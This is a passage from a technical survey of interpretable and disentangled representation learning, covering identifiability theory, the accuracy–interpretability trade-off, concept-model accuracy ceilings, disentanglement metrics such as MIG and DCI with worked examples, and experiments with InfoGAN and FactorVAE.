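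Under these assumptions, the recovered statistics may still be an unknown linear mixture of the true ones. If k is at least 2 and the decoder is smooth enough, the mixture reduces to a reordering, and each recovered variable is a function of a single factor. For k = 1, the same guarantee requires a statistic that is not monotonic, such as z² for a normal variable whose variance changes. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that the linear mixture remains when the factors are normal and only their means change, as in the example above.

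These guarantees hold for a VAE in the limit of infinite data, provided its encoder can represent the true distribution of codes and training finds the best solution. Khemakhem and colleagues also published a result for discrete observations, but withdrew it after finding an error in the proof. They tested the continuous case on five artificial signals, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 samples and mixed by a neural network. When u was the segment number, iVAE's variables had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true signals. An ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the signals.

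### Pairs, experiments and causes

Pairs of images can replace labels if some factors are known to stay the same within each pair. Suppose three independent normal factors produce the images, and each pair shares z₁ while z₂ and z₃ take new values. A model that requires one latent variable to match exactly within each pair cannot mix z₁ with z₂, because the mixture would change whenever z₂ did. It can still rotate z₂ and z₃ into each other, since both always change. Adding pairs that share only z₂ rules out this rotation. The order and scale of the variables are still undetermined.

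Moran and Aragam review results of this kind for images paired with altered copies. An altered copy is useful only to the extent that it leaves the shared factors unchanged. If cropping a photograph also changes an object's apparent size, then size is one of the factors that vary.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues proved a related theorem for their mass-and-charge setting, in which experiments reveal fixed properties of an object. They showed that the variables shared by several experiments separate from the rest, up to an invertible transformation of the shared variables. The theorem requires a code without redundant variables and measurements that determine all the variables used to predict them. Their network approximates these conditions, and they support the claim that training reaches them with a heuristic argument and numerical tests, but do not prove it.

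All the examples so far have independent factors. Causal representation learning allows factors to depend on each other, and tries to recover both the factors and the graph of which factor influences which. It relies on assumptions about the decoder or the factors, or on interventions, which change a factor from outside. A "perfect" intervention also cuts the factor off from its usual causes, while a "soft" one may leave those links in place. Moran and Aragam describe the following guarantees, among others.

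| Assumptions and data | What one can recover |
|---|---|
| Every factor has observed features that depend on it alone, and the decoder and the factors' covariance meet further conditions | Each factor, up to order and an invertible function of its own |
| The factors form distinct Gaussian clusters; the decoder is piecewise linear and maps no two codes to the same output | Each factor, up to order and a linear change of scale |
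| A perfect intervention on each factor; Gaussian factors with linear causal relations; a differentiable decoder that maps no two codes to the same output | Each factor up to an individual transformation and order, and the causal graph |
| Soft interventions; linear causal relations | Which factors lie upstream of which, but not the full graph unless it is also sparse |
| Two perfect interventions on each factor that change its distribution almost everywhere; no fixed form for the causal relations | The factors and the causal graph |

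Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that, even with a linear decoder, recovering the graph requires at least one intervention on every latent factor. Biologists can switch off individual genes, but nobody can intervene on every factor behind a collection of ordinary photographs.

Recovering a factor does not make it meaningful. Moran and Aragam point out that principal components are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. Even a recovered variable that people would call "size" might measure physical size or file size, and determining which requires labels or other outside information.

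### Approximation error and estimation error

For classifiers, Dziugaite and colleagues analysed the cost of a restriction without defining interpretability. Let H be all the available classifiers and H_I the subset that someone judges interpretable. Training picks the classifier in a given set that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample S. If R(h) is the error rate of classifier h on new data and R*(H) is the lowest error rate in H, the chosen classifier ĥ satisfies

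$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{R^*(H)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-R^*(H)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error would remain even with unlimited data. Estimation error arises because a finite sample can make an inferior classifier look best. Restricting H to H_I cannot lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error by leaving fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Accuracy falls only when the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error drops.

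A small example shows both effects. Each input has ten yes-or-no attributes, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. The label equals the first attribute, except that it flips when attributes two to five are all "yes", which happens in 1/16 of cases. The interpretable classifiers are the 20 rules that copy one attribute or its opposite. The unrestricted learner is a lookup table that stores the label of each combination in the training data and assigns random labels to the others.

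| Training examples | Error of the one-attribute rule | Expected error of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25% | 45.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.25% | 18.8% |
| 5,000 | 6.25% | 0.4% |

The rule's error is all approximation error, because 100 examples are almost certainly enough to pick the right attribute. The table's error is all estimation error, and it falls below the rule's after about 2,130 examples. Someone who compared the two using 1,000 examples would therefore conclude that interpretability improves accuracy, but with 5,000 they would conclude that it reduces accuracy.

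Learning theory generalizes this pattern using the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. The lookup table has a VC dimension of 1,024. The 20 rules have one of at most 4, because labelling five inputs in every possible way would take 32 rules. With m training examples and a VC dimension of V, estimation error is at most of the order of √(V/m), plus a term that depends on the chosen confidence level. Once m far exceeds the VC dimension of H, restricting the model can reduce estimation error only a little.

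Such bounds are a limited guide to deep networks for two reasons. First, they describe the worst case, and a set of classifiers with a very large VC dimension may behave like a much smaller set on the actual data. Second, the bounds for the restricted and unrestricted sets can shrink at different rates. If the best unrestricted classifier makes almost no errors, the bound for its set may shrink like C/m, where C measures capacity and m is the number of examples, while the bound for a restricted set that cannot fit the data shrinks more slowly, like √(C/m). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, an unrestricted set with a capacity of 100 would then have a bound of 1%, and a restricted set with a capacity of 25 would have a bound of 5%.

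Neither error measures the difficulty of the search, which was the obstacle in Dziugaite and colleagues' example from logic. The short, readable formula joins three conditions with "or", and each condition is a list of required input values joined with "and". The longer formula is a list of three-way "or" statements that must all hold. With 20 inputs, there are 40 possible literals (an input or its negation), so there are 40³ = 64,000 candidate statements. The number of training examples guaranteed to be enough grows with n, the number of inputs, for the short formula and with n³ for the long one, but finding the short formula takes far more computation.

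This analysis covers binary classification and assumes that each classifier is either interpretable or not, regardless of the training sample. It would not apply directly if people judged whether a network was interpretable by inspecting its behaviour on its training images. The inequality for approximation error also holds for reconstruction error and likelihood.

### The argument from many near-optimal models

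Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic of black-box models, disputes that the approximation error has to rise much. Dziugaite and colleagues cite her 2018 paper for examples of interpretable models that match the state of the art and cases where choosing an interpretable model improved performance. Semenova and Rudin proposed a way to test whether a problem has models that are both simple and accurate. They consider the set of all models whose loss is close to the best, often called the Rashomon set. If that set is large, it may well include a simple model. If it does, then in Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, restricting the choice to simple models adds little approximation error and may reduce estimation error by more.

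The argument becomes exact if every model lies within some distance r of an interpretable one and the near-optimal set contains a ball of radius r. The interpretable model nearest to the ball's centre then lies in the ball, so it is near-optimal. Having many near-optimal models is not enough without the first condition, since they might all lie far from any interpretable one.

Evidence from smaller models broadly suggests that restricting a model to be interpretable loses little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were more accurate than the best transparent method, but by less than 5% on average. The review also cites a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off,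 though its supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Neither comparison shows that a readable model can come close to the accuracy of a deep network trained on images.

Counting networks with different weights can also mislead, because many of them compute the same function. Reordering the 100 units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, gives 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, such networks, and none is easier to read than the others. The distance in the condition above must therefore compare the functions that the models compute. If "interpretable" means being a decision tree that examines only ten pixels, the condition fails, because no such tree computes a function close to that of most useful image classifiers.

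When only the latent variables have to be readable, a classifier can sometimes meet this requirement without changing its predictions. Suppose some weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer equals an object's hue. One can change coordinates so that a single variable holds this sum, then adjust the final layer to undo the change. Every prediction stays the same, and the hue is now readable. This works for several factors at once if each has its own weighted sum and none of these sums can be computed as a weighted sum of the others. The method cannot recover a factor that the classifier has discarded or simplify the calculation of hue from pixels, and the remaining variables may stay unreadable.

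### Two ceilings on prediction from concepts

We can sometimes calculate the approximation error exactly. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then uses only those concepts to predict the label. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and two of them, say two species of gull, have the same concept description. The model cannot tell these two apart, so at best it misclassifies half of the examples from these two classes, and its accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

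More generally, the best possible accuracy from concepts c is the total, over all concept descriptions, of the probability of the most common class with that description:

$$A_{\max}=\sum_c \max_y\, p(c,y)$$

If three classes shared one description, the maximum accuracy would fall to 80%. If two gull classes made up 15% and 5% of the images, always naming the more common one would lower accuracy by only 5 percentage points. Adding a concept that distinguishes the gulls would raise these limits, but more training images or a larger network would not.

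The form of the predictor also limits accuracy. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present (exclusive-or), and all four combinations are equally common. The concepts determine the label completely. A linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. To be correct when neither concept is present, it needs b ≤ 0. To be correct when just one is present, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so it wrongly predicts "yes" when both are present. It can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, which limits its accuracy to 75%.

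Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use exclusive-or to separate two kinds of interpretability. The label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on named concepts, and functional interpretability if people can read the rule that produces it. A neural network applied to the two concepts has representation interpretability and can reach 100% accuracy. A linear layer has functional interpretability, but to reach 100% it needs a side channel, a path for information that bypasses the concepts. One extra number s, equal to 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, is enough, because c₁ + c₂ − 2s equals the label. A high-accuracy model may therefore depend on its side channel even when its concepts fully determine the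 label. If a person names s "both present" and makes it a concept, the linear layer needs no side channel.

Debot and Marra measure this dependence by replacing the side channel with a value unrelated to the input and counting how many predictions stay the same. The accuracy ceilings limit how many can. If the full model is always right and the concepts alone allow at most 90% accuracy, at least 10% of its predictions must change. For the linear exclusive-or model, at least 25% must change.

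Both ceilings assume that a concept is either present or absent. Real models often pass on scores between 0 and 1, so they can exceed a ceiling through leakage. In the exclusive-or task, a network could output 0 and 0 when neither concept is present, 1 for the present concept and 0.45 for the absent one when only one is present, and 0.55 and 0.55 when both are. Every score rounds to the correct value. The sums are 0, 1.45 and 1.10, so a linear layer that answers "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.3 is always right. Rounding the scores and refitting the layer would reduce its accuracy to at most 75%.

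## Scores for interpretable latent factors

Plotting accuracy against interpretability requires a number for interpretability. When researchers know a dataset's true factors, as they do for 3D Shapes, they can get one by comparing those factors with the latent variables. They have proposed about a dozen ways to do this, and the same latent variables can score high on one and low on another.

A latent code can fall short in three ways. One latent variable may respond to both wall colour and floor colour, several latent variables may encode wall colour, or the code may record wall colour too imprecisely for anyone to recover it. Eastwood and Williams (2018) called the corresponding good properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) call them modularity, compactness and explicitness, and recommend measuring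 each separately.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

The β-VAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced with their model, is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor was held fixed in a set of images. To make each example for the classifier, the evaluator picks a factor at random, say wall colour, and draws two batches of images that all share one value of it while the other factors vary. The evaluator encodes the images, pairs them across the two batches, takes the absolute difference in each latent variable and averages over the pairs. If one variable records only wall colour, its average difference is close to zero. The list of averages is the classifier's input. With six factors, guessing would score 1/6.

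*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* used 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples, each made from 64 pairs of images. Scoring one model this way requires drawing 1.92 million images.

The FactorVAE score uses variances and a simpler classifier. The evaluator first measures each variable's variance over 10,000 random images and drops variables that barely vary. They then draw batches of 64 images that share one factor value. For each batch, they find the variable with the smallest variance relative to its overall variance and pair it with the fixed factor. After 10,000 batches, the classifier assigns each variable to the factor it was paired with most often. The score is the share of new batches for which the classifier predicts the right factor.

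The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores differ when a code omits a factor. Suppose five variables each record a different one of the six factors in 3D Shapes, and none records scale. When scale is fixed, all five variables keep changing. A linear classifier can learn that this pattern means "scale", so the β-VAE score can reach 100%. The FactorVAE rule still selects one of the five variables and predicts the factor that variable records, so it misclassifies the scale examples and the score is about 5/6, or 83%.

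Both scores can fail to detect variables that mix factors. Carbonneau and colleagues built codes in which every variable mixed two factors and every factor affected two variables. The β-VAE score stayed perfect even when each variable mixed its two factors equally, because each factor still had its own recognisable pair of variables.

Both also need images in which one factor stays fixed while the rest vary. These usually come from a simulator or a dataset with every combination of factor values, such as 3D Shapes. Adel and colleagues objected to this requirement and proposed a score that needs only a test sample with labelled attributes.

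### Scores built from a table of factors and variables

The other main scores also need only a sample of images with known factor values. Computing each score involves filling in a table with one row per factor and one column per latent variable, then reducing the table to a single number.

**The mutual information gap (MIG)**, from Chen and colleagues, fills the table with mutual information. For each factor v, it subtracts the second-highest entry in the row from the highest and divides by the factor's entropy:

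$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(v_k;z_{\text{best}})-I(v_k;z_{\text{second}})}{H(v_k)}$$

Here K is the number of factors. MIG is high when each factor has one variable that carries far more information about it than any other does. It mostly measures completeness, and a variable that encodes two factors can still get the maximum score for both.

**Separated attribute predictability (SAP)** uses the same kind of gap but measures how well each variable alone predicts each factor. This is the R² of a linear regression (the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains) for a continuous factor, and a classifier's accuracy for a categorical one.

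**Modularity**, from Ridgeway and Mozer, uses the mutual information table column by column. For variable j, let v* be the factor with the highest entry. The variable's score is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq *} I(v_k;z_j)^2}{(K-1)\,I(v_*;z_j)^2}$$

and the overall score is the plain average over variables. A variable that shares information with only one factor scores 1.

**The three DCI scores**, from Eastwood and Williams, start from a predictor trained to recover each factor from the whole code. The predictor may be a lasso (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero) or a collection of decision trees. The table entry R_kj is the importance of variable j in predicting factor k. Dividing each column by its sum gives shares p_kj, and the disentanglement of variable j is one minus the entropy of its shares:

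$$D_j=1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{kj}\log_K p_{kj}$$

The overall disentanglement score is the average of the D_j, weighted by each latent variable's share of the total importance in the table. Completeness is the average over factors of the same formula applied to each row, with the number of latent variables as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness is the predictor's error, often rescaled so that 1 is best.

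| Score | High when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Fixing each factor leaves a recognisable pattern | Blended variables; one missing factor |
| FactorVAE | Each factor has a variable that varies least when the factor is fixed | A factor spread over several variables |
| MIG | One variable leads clearly on each factor | A variable that holds two factors |
| SAP | One variable leads clearly in predicting each factor | A variable that holds two factors |
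| Modularity | Each variable informs about one factor | A factor absent from the code |
| DCI disentanglement | Each variable helps predict one factor | Several copies of one factor |
| DCI completeness | One variable is enough to predict each factor | A variable that holds two factors |
| DCI informativeness | The code as a whole predicts the factors | Any mixing that the predictor can undo |

### A worked example

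Take two factors with an entropy of 1 bit each, and three latent variables. The entries are mutual information in bits.

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Factor 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for factor 1 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for factor 2, so the MIG is 0.45.

To compute DCI disentanglement, we can treat the same numbers as importances, though a trained predictor would produce somewhat different ones. The first column splits 69% to 31%, which has an entropy of 0.89 bits, so z₁ scores 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. The second splits 17% to 83% and scores 0.35. The third belongs entirely to factor 2 and scores 1. Weighting these scores by each column's share of the total importance (65%, 30% and 5%) gives 0.07 + 0.11 + 0.05, or about 0.23.

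The same table gives a DCI completeness of 0.42 and a modularity of 0.92. Informativeness cannot be calculated from the table because it depends on how much information the three variables carry together. For factor 2, that could be anywhere from 0.5 bits, if z₁ and z₃ only repeat part of what z₂ contains, to the full bit.

Modularity and DCI disentanglement are meant to measure the same property, but modularity is 0.92 here and DCI disentanglement is 0.23. Most of the difference comes from z₁, which is informative about both factors. Modularity squares the ratio 0.4/0.9 to get 0.20, which leaves z₁ with a score of 0.80. DCI disentanglement uses entropy and gives z₁ a much lower score, because a 69–31 split has almost as much entropy as an even one.

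The modularity and DCI scores also differ because modularity gives z₃, which carries almost no information, the same weight as z₁. If DCI weighted them equally too, its score would rise from 0.23 to 0.49.

MIG ignores all but the two largest entries in a row. If z₃ carried 0.4 bits about factor 2 instead of 0.1, MIG would still be 0.45, while completeness would fall from 0.42 to 0.35. For this reason, *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) prefers entropy-based scores to gap-based ones.

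### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets and checked whether different scores ranked the models in the same order. All the scores except modularity were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, and mildly correlated on the other datasets. The β-VAE score agreed especially well with the FactorVAE score, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

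MIG and DCI disentanglement can agree even though MIG measures whether each factor is captured by a single variable, while DCI disentanglement measures whether each variable captures a single factor. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a code represents every factor and has exactly as many variables as factors, perfect disentanglement guarantees perfect completeness. With a few extra variables, the two can differ but may still rise and fall together. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) also cautions that correlated scores need not measure the same property. Conversely, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that modularity is intended to measure the same property as DCI disentanglement but behaves differently in practice.

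A correlation across thousands of models is also little help in choosing a single model. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code size on Cars3D (images of cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys), then ranked the models by each score. The rankings were often only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated, so two people using different scores to tune the same model would have picked different settings.

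Scores for newer models still differ widely between metrics. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) used 3D Shapes to train image autoencoders whose decoders remove noise step by step. Over ten runs, one variant averaged 0.97 on the FactorVAE score and 0.93 on DCI disentanglement, which on their own would make the problem look nearly solved, but it averaged only 0.40 on MIG.

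Scores with the same name may measure different things in different papers. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) defines DCI disentanglement as the concentration of each factor in one variable, which Eastwood and Williams call completeness, and defines completeness as what they call disentanglement. It also describes SAP as a comparison between the best single variable and a model that uses all of them.

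### Bins, noise and the choice of predictor

Two groups using the same formula can get different results because they estimate the table's entries differently. The usual way to estimate mutual information is to sort each variable's values into bins and count. Suppose one variable encodes both wall colour and floor colour in 3D Shapes as 10 × wall + floor, which gives 100 levels. With 100 bins, the measured information about each colour is the full 3.3 bits. With 20 bins, each bin covers one wall colour and five floor colours, so the measured information about floor colour drops to 1 bit. If no other variable encodes either colour, the MIG for floor colour is 1 with 100 bins and 0.3 with 20, though the code is the same. Binning hides any information finer than a bin, including some of the leakage that audits of concept models look for with other methods.

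Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes in which each variable was a stretched version of one factor, so every score should have been perfect. Equal-width bins put most images in the middle few, and many scores fell. Bins that each hold the same number of images avoid this problem, because stretching a variable without reordering its values keeps the same images in each bin. *GDLAM* (2026), which scores codes for robot movements, uses 20 such bins to measure modularity.

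When Carbonneau and colleagues added noise to perfectly separated codes, the information-based scores dropped, while DCI disentanglement and completeness were less affected. Suppose a variable records only one factor, of entropy 1 bit, but so noisily that it carries 0.5 bits, and no other variable records that factor. Its MIG is 0.5, although it is perfectly disentangled. Raising β in a β-VAE adds this kind of noise, so a fall in MIG at high β may reflect lost information rather than mixed factors. If so, the interpretability axis of the trade-off plot partly measures accuracy.

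One weakness of DCI is that its scores depend on the choice and tuning of its predictor. With a lasso, DCI scored pure noise above 0.3 on disentanglement and completeness, because the lasso sets some weights to zero and leaves accidental differences among the rest. Carbonneau and colleagues judged DCI with a random forest the best all-round choice, but found it by far the slowest to compute. A poorly tuned forest also overfits, which makes a code look more informative and less disentangled than it is.

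*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* combined every way of filling in the table with every way of reducing it to a number, in order to separate the two sources of disagreement. It found that both steps produced systematic differences.

### Factors spread over several variables

Completeness is not always desirable. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, although both are the same direction. Storing its sine and cosine avoids the jump but uses two variables. Carbonneau and colleagues scored codes of this kind and codes that held two or four copies of each factor.

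| Variables for each factor | DCI disentanglement (forest) | DCI completeness (forest) | DCI completeness (lasso) | SAP | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine of an angle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Two copies | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four copies | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Someone who looked only at MIG would reject all three codes, although no variable in them mixes factors. The lasso has the opposite problem. One copy is enough to predict the factor, so the lasso sets the weights of the others to zero, which gives perfect completeness. SAP's 0.6 for sine and cosine is an artifact of linear regression. Over a full turn, a linear fit on the sine explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in the angle, and a linear fit on the cosine explains none.

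Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that disentanglement matters more than completeness in practice. Many things people treat as one factor, such as lighting or a speaker's identity, have several dimensions, and nobody can list them all.

### Correlated factors, missing factors and extra variables

Carbonneau and colleagues used independent factors in their tests. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, relaxed this assumption and others, again using hand-built codes of known quality. They focused on DCI disentanglement, R² and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one latent variable and averages the correlations. MCC was the most common score in their review of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, appearing in 25 papers, while DCI appeared in two.

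Correlated factors inflate MCC. Suppose a code's two variables are v₁ + 0.8v₂ and v₂ + 0.8v₁, where the factors v₁ and v₂ each have variance 1. The MCC is 0.78 if the factors are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9, although the code mixes them the same way in both cases. Joshi and colleagues proved that in such cases MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1. DCI disentanglement was instead too low, falling close to zero even for moderately mixed codes, which made them hard to distinguish from codes with no information.

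For correlated factors, they recommend R², which was stable. But any invertible linear mixture of the factors also gets a perfect R², so the score measures how much information the latent variables carry about the factors, not whether each variable is interpretable.

Incomplete codes cause a different error. MCC gave a perfect score to a code that kept one factor out of ten, because it counts only matched pairs. But some omissions are harmless. For example, a code that records current and resistance loses nothing by omitting voltage, which is their product. None of the scores accounted for this.

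The list of factors may also be incomplete. Carbonneau and colleagues took perfect codes for eight factors and scored them against only some of those factors. The modularity score fell because it gives full weight to variables that match none of the listed factors, whereas DCI gives them little weight.

Extra latent variables distort scores too. For a code that mixed five factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of variables grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Random numbers reached an MCC of 0.83 when there was one latent variable for every two samples. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise scoring a random code of the same size as a baseline, and distrusting MCC when there are fewer than ten samples per variable. Sparse autoencoders, which have their own measures, usually have fewer than ten.

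Several later scores repair particular failures:

- **MIG-sup** takes the gap down each column, so it penalises a variable that holds two factors, which MIG ignores. In the worked example it is 0.33.
- **JEMMIG** keeps MIG's gap but adds a penalty for anything else that the best variable contains.
- **DCI-ES**, from Eastwood and colleagues (2023), extends DCI to codes with more or fewer variables than factors. It adds a score for size and one for explicitness, meaning how simple a predictor can be and still recover the factors. A code that only a very flexible predictor can decode no longer looks as good as one that a straight line can.
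- **InfoMEC**, from Hsu and colleagues (2023), gives modularity, explicitness and compactness a separate information-based score each, where MIG offers one number.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) adapts DCI to video and other sequences by flattening each sequence of codes before scoring it. None of these changes removes the need for factor labels. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, no score was reliable in every setting.

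### Scoring without known factors

The oldest way to judge a code without factor labels is to inspect latent traversals by eye. A researcher encodes an image, changes one latent variable in steps, and decodes each result to produce a row of images. If only the wall colour changes across the row, the variable plausibly encodes wall colour. Adel and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, holding a variable for stroke thickness fixed while changing one for the digit's identity. Every row contained all ten digits, but in no particular order, and the researchers sorted them for display.

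A traversal needs a decoder, so it cannot be applied directly to an ordinary classifier. It also shows a variable's effect only on the chosen starting images, and a variable that changes wall colour in one scene might change the object's shape in another.

Quantities from training are another option and need no labels, but Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between the disentanglement scores and reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or total correlation. Rasal and colleagues trained one small model 25 times on 3D Shapes and got similar reconstructions but very different disentanglement.

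Training penalises total correlation, a measure of dependence, among codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, while most evaluations use only the distribution's mean. In Locatello and colleagues' models, stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less dependent on one another but the means more dependent.

One could also tune a method on a labelled dataset and reuse the settings elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues tested this by choosing the best settings for one random starting point and comparing the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The tuned settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same, in 59.3% when only the dataset changed, and in 54.9%, little better than chance, when both changed.

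Good settings would not be enough to ensure a high score, because the method and penalty strength together explained 59% of the variation in scores and the rest came from the random starting point. In 2019 the group called model selection without labels an unsolved problem.

The remaining approach is to test whether a code helps with a later task. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each code. Higher disentanglement scores went with higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but not on the other datasets. They also divided the accuracy from 100 training examples by the accuracy from 10,000, to see whether disentangled codes let a classifier learn from less data. They found no reliable link between this ratio and the disentanglement scores. They caution that few of the models were well disentangled.

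A code's usefulness for prediction is a poor measure of its readability, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation of the code and predict just as well.

A variable can score well even if no one can understand it. For example, a variable that encodes wall colours in scrambled order can still get perfect scores on MIG, modularity and DCI with decision trees. The people who made the dataset supplied the label "wall colour", and the scores measure only how well the variable tracks that label. Experiments with people are needed to test whether a reader could work out the variable's meaning or predict what changing it would do. Locatello and colleagues list interpretability among the possible benefits that they did not test.

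## Controlled experiments on data with known factors

Most disentanglement scores require the true factor values of every image, so researchers have run most of their experiments on computer-generated images. They can then check exactly which factors a model recovered and compare that with how well it reconstructs the images.

### Image sets with known factors

Five factors determine each 64-by-64-pixel image in dSprites: shape (3 values), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Like 3D Shapes, the dataset includes every combination once, so the factors are exactly independent. An experimenter can therefore hold one factor fixed and vary the rest. Photographs of real faces don't allow this, because no one can photograph the same person at every age and in all lighting conditions.

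Locatello and colleagues made three harder versions of dSprites by giving the shape a random colour, filling the background with noise, or replacing the background with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. The listed factors determine every pixel in the original dSprites but not in these versions, so a model that reconstructs the whole image also has to encode details that no listed factor describes.

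### InfoGAN

The training objective of an ordinary GAN doesn't encourage any of its noise variables to have a meaning of its own. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split these variables into plain noise z and a short code c. They then rewarded the generator G for making images from which one can recover c. If V(D,G) is the usual contest between discriminator and generator, the new objective is

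$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;V(D,G)-\lambda\,I\big(c;G(z,c)\big)$$

Calculating this mutual information requires the true distribution of codes given an image, which is unknown. InfoGAN therefore trains another network, Q, to guess the code from the generated image x. For any Q,

$$I\big(c;G(z,c)\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\,|\,x)\big]+H(c)$$

The difference between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of codes and Q's estimate of it, so the bound tightens as Q improves. Each training step draws a code and some noise, generates an image, and adjusts both G and Q so that Q predicts the code more accurately. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator and adds very little computation.

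Chen, Duan and colleagues trained InfoGAN on MNIST digits using a code with ten equally likely categories, which has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Their lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the generated images quickly reached about 2.30 nats, so the category could be recovered almost perfectly from an image. In an ordinary GAN given the same code, they found little mutual information between the code and the images.

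A perfect bound means only that Q can distinguish ten groups of images, which could have been ten stroke widths. The groups mostly corresponded to the ten digits. After matching each category to a digit, the researchers could use the code as a classifier with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. Two continuous codes controlled the digit's slant and width. On rendered faces, other continuous codes controlled the angle of the head, the lighting and the width of the face. The evidence for what the continuous codes controlled was latent traversals, which people judged by eye.

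Chen, Duan and colleagues wrote that InfoGAN "essentially comes for *free*" with a GAN, meaning that it adds almost no computation to training. This does not show whether the images become less realistic.

### How FactorVAE estimates total correlation

InfoGAN rewards mutual information between image and code, whereas β-VAE penalises it. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih took this as a sign that the penalty might be unnecessary, though they noted that the mutual information involves generated images in InfoGAN and real ones in β-VAE. Their method, FactorVAE, therefore puts extra weight only on total correlation.

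To avoid going through the whole dataset for every code, FactorVAE turns the estimate of total correlation into a classification task:

1. Encode a batch of 64 images and draw one code for each.
2. Encode a second batch, then shuffle each latent variable separately across it. A shuffled code might take its first variable from image 12 and its second from image 40. Each variable keeps its own distribution, but any dependence between variables disappears.
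3. Train a discriminator to output D(z), the probability that a code z is unshuffled.
4. Average log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over the unshuffled codes, and use the result as the total correlation in the VAE's loss.

For an ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals the ratio of a code's probability under q(z) to its probability under the product of the q(z_j). The average logarithm of this ratio is the total correlation. In the earlier example, two latent variables both record object colour in 3D Shapes, and their total correlation is ln 10. The two variables match in every unshuffled code but in only one in ten shuffled codes. A matching pair is therefore ten times as likely to come from an unshuffled code as from a shuffled one, so the ideal D is 10/11 and the estimate is exactly ln 10.

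Real discriminators are less accurate, and on dSprites their estimate of the total correlation was always too low. The true value still fell during training, and fell further for larger penalty weights γ, so the estimate pushed the encoder in the right direction. Training was also stable, which Kim and Mnih attribute to the small number of latent variables. Codes of ten numbers are easier to compare than whole images.

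### Reconstruction error against disentanglement

Kim and Mnih trained β-VAE and FactorVAE at many penalty weights and plotted reconstruction error against FactorVAE score, both averaged over ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

| Dataset | Method and weight | Reconstruction error | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE, β = 4 | about 45 | about 0.73 |
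| dSprites | FactorVAE, γ = 40 | about 45 | about 0.82 |
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE, β = 24 | 3,570 | similar to FactorVAE |
| 3D Shapes | FactorVAE, γ = 36 | 3,515 | similar to β-VAE |

FactorVAE therefore had the better trade-off on both sets, and its error was barely higher than an ordinary VAE's. As a percentage of 3,515, the gap of 55 on 3D Shapes is misleadingly small, because part of that error is unavoidable for any model. The loss treats each pixel's brightness as a probability, so even a perfect reconstruction of a mid-grey value adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the error. On dSprites, where every pixel is black or white, a perfect decoder would have zero error.

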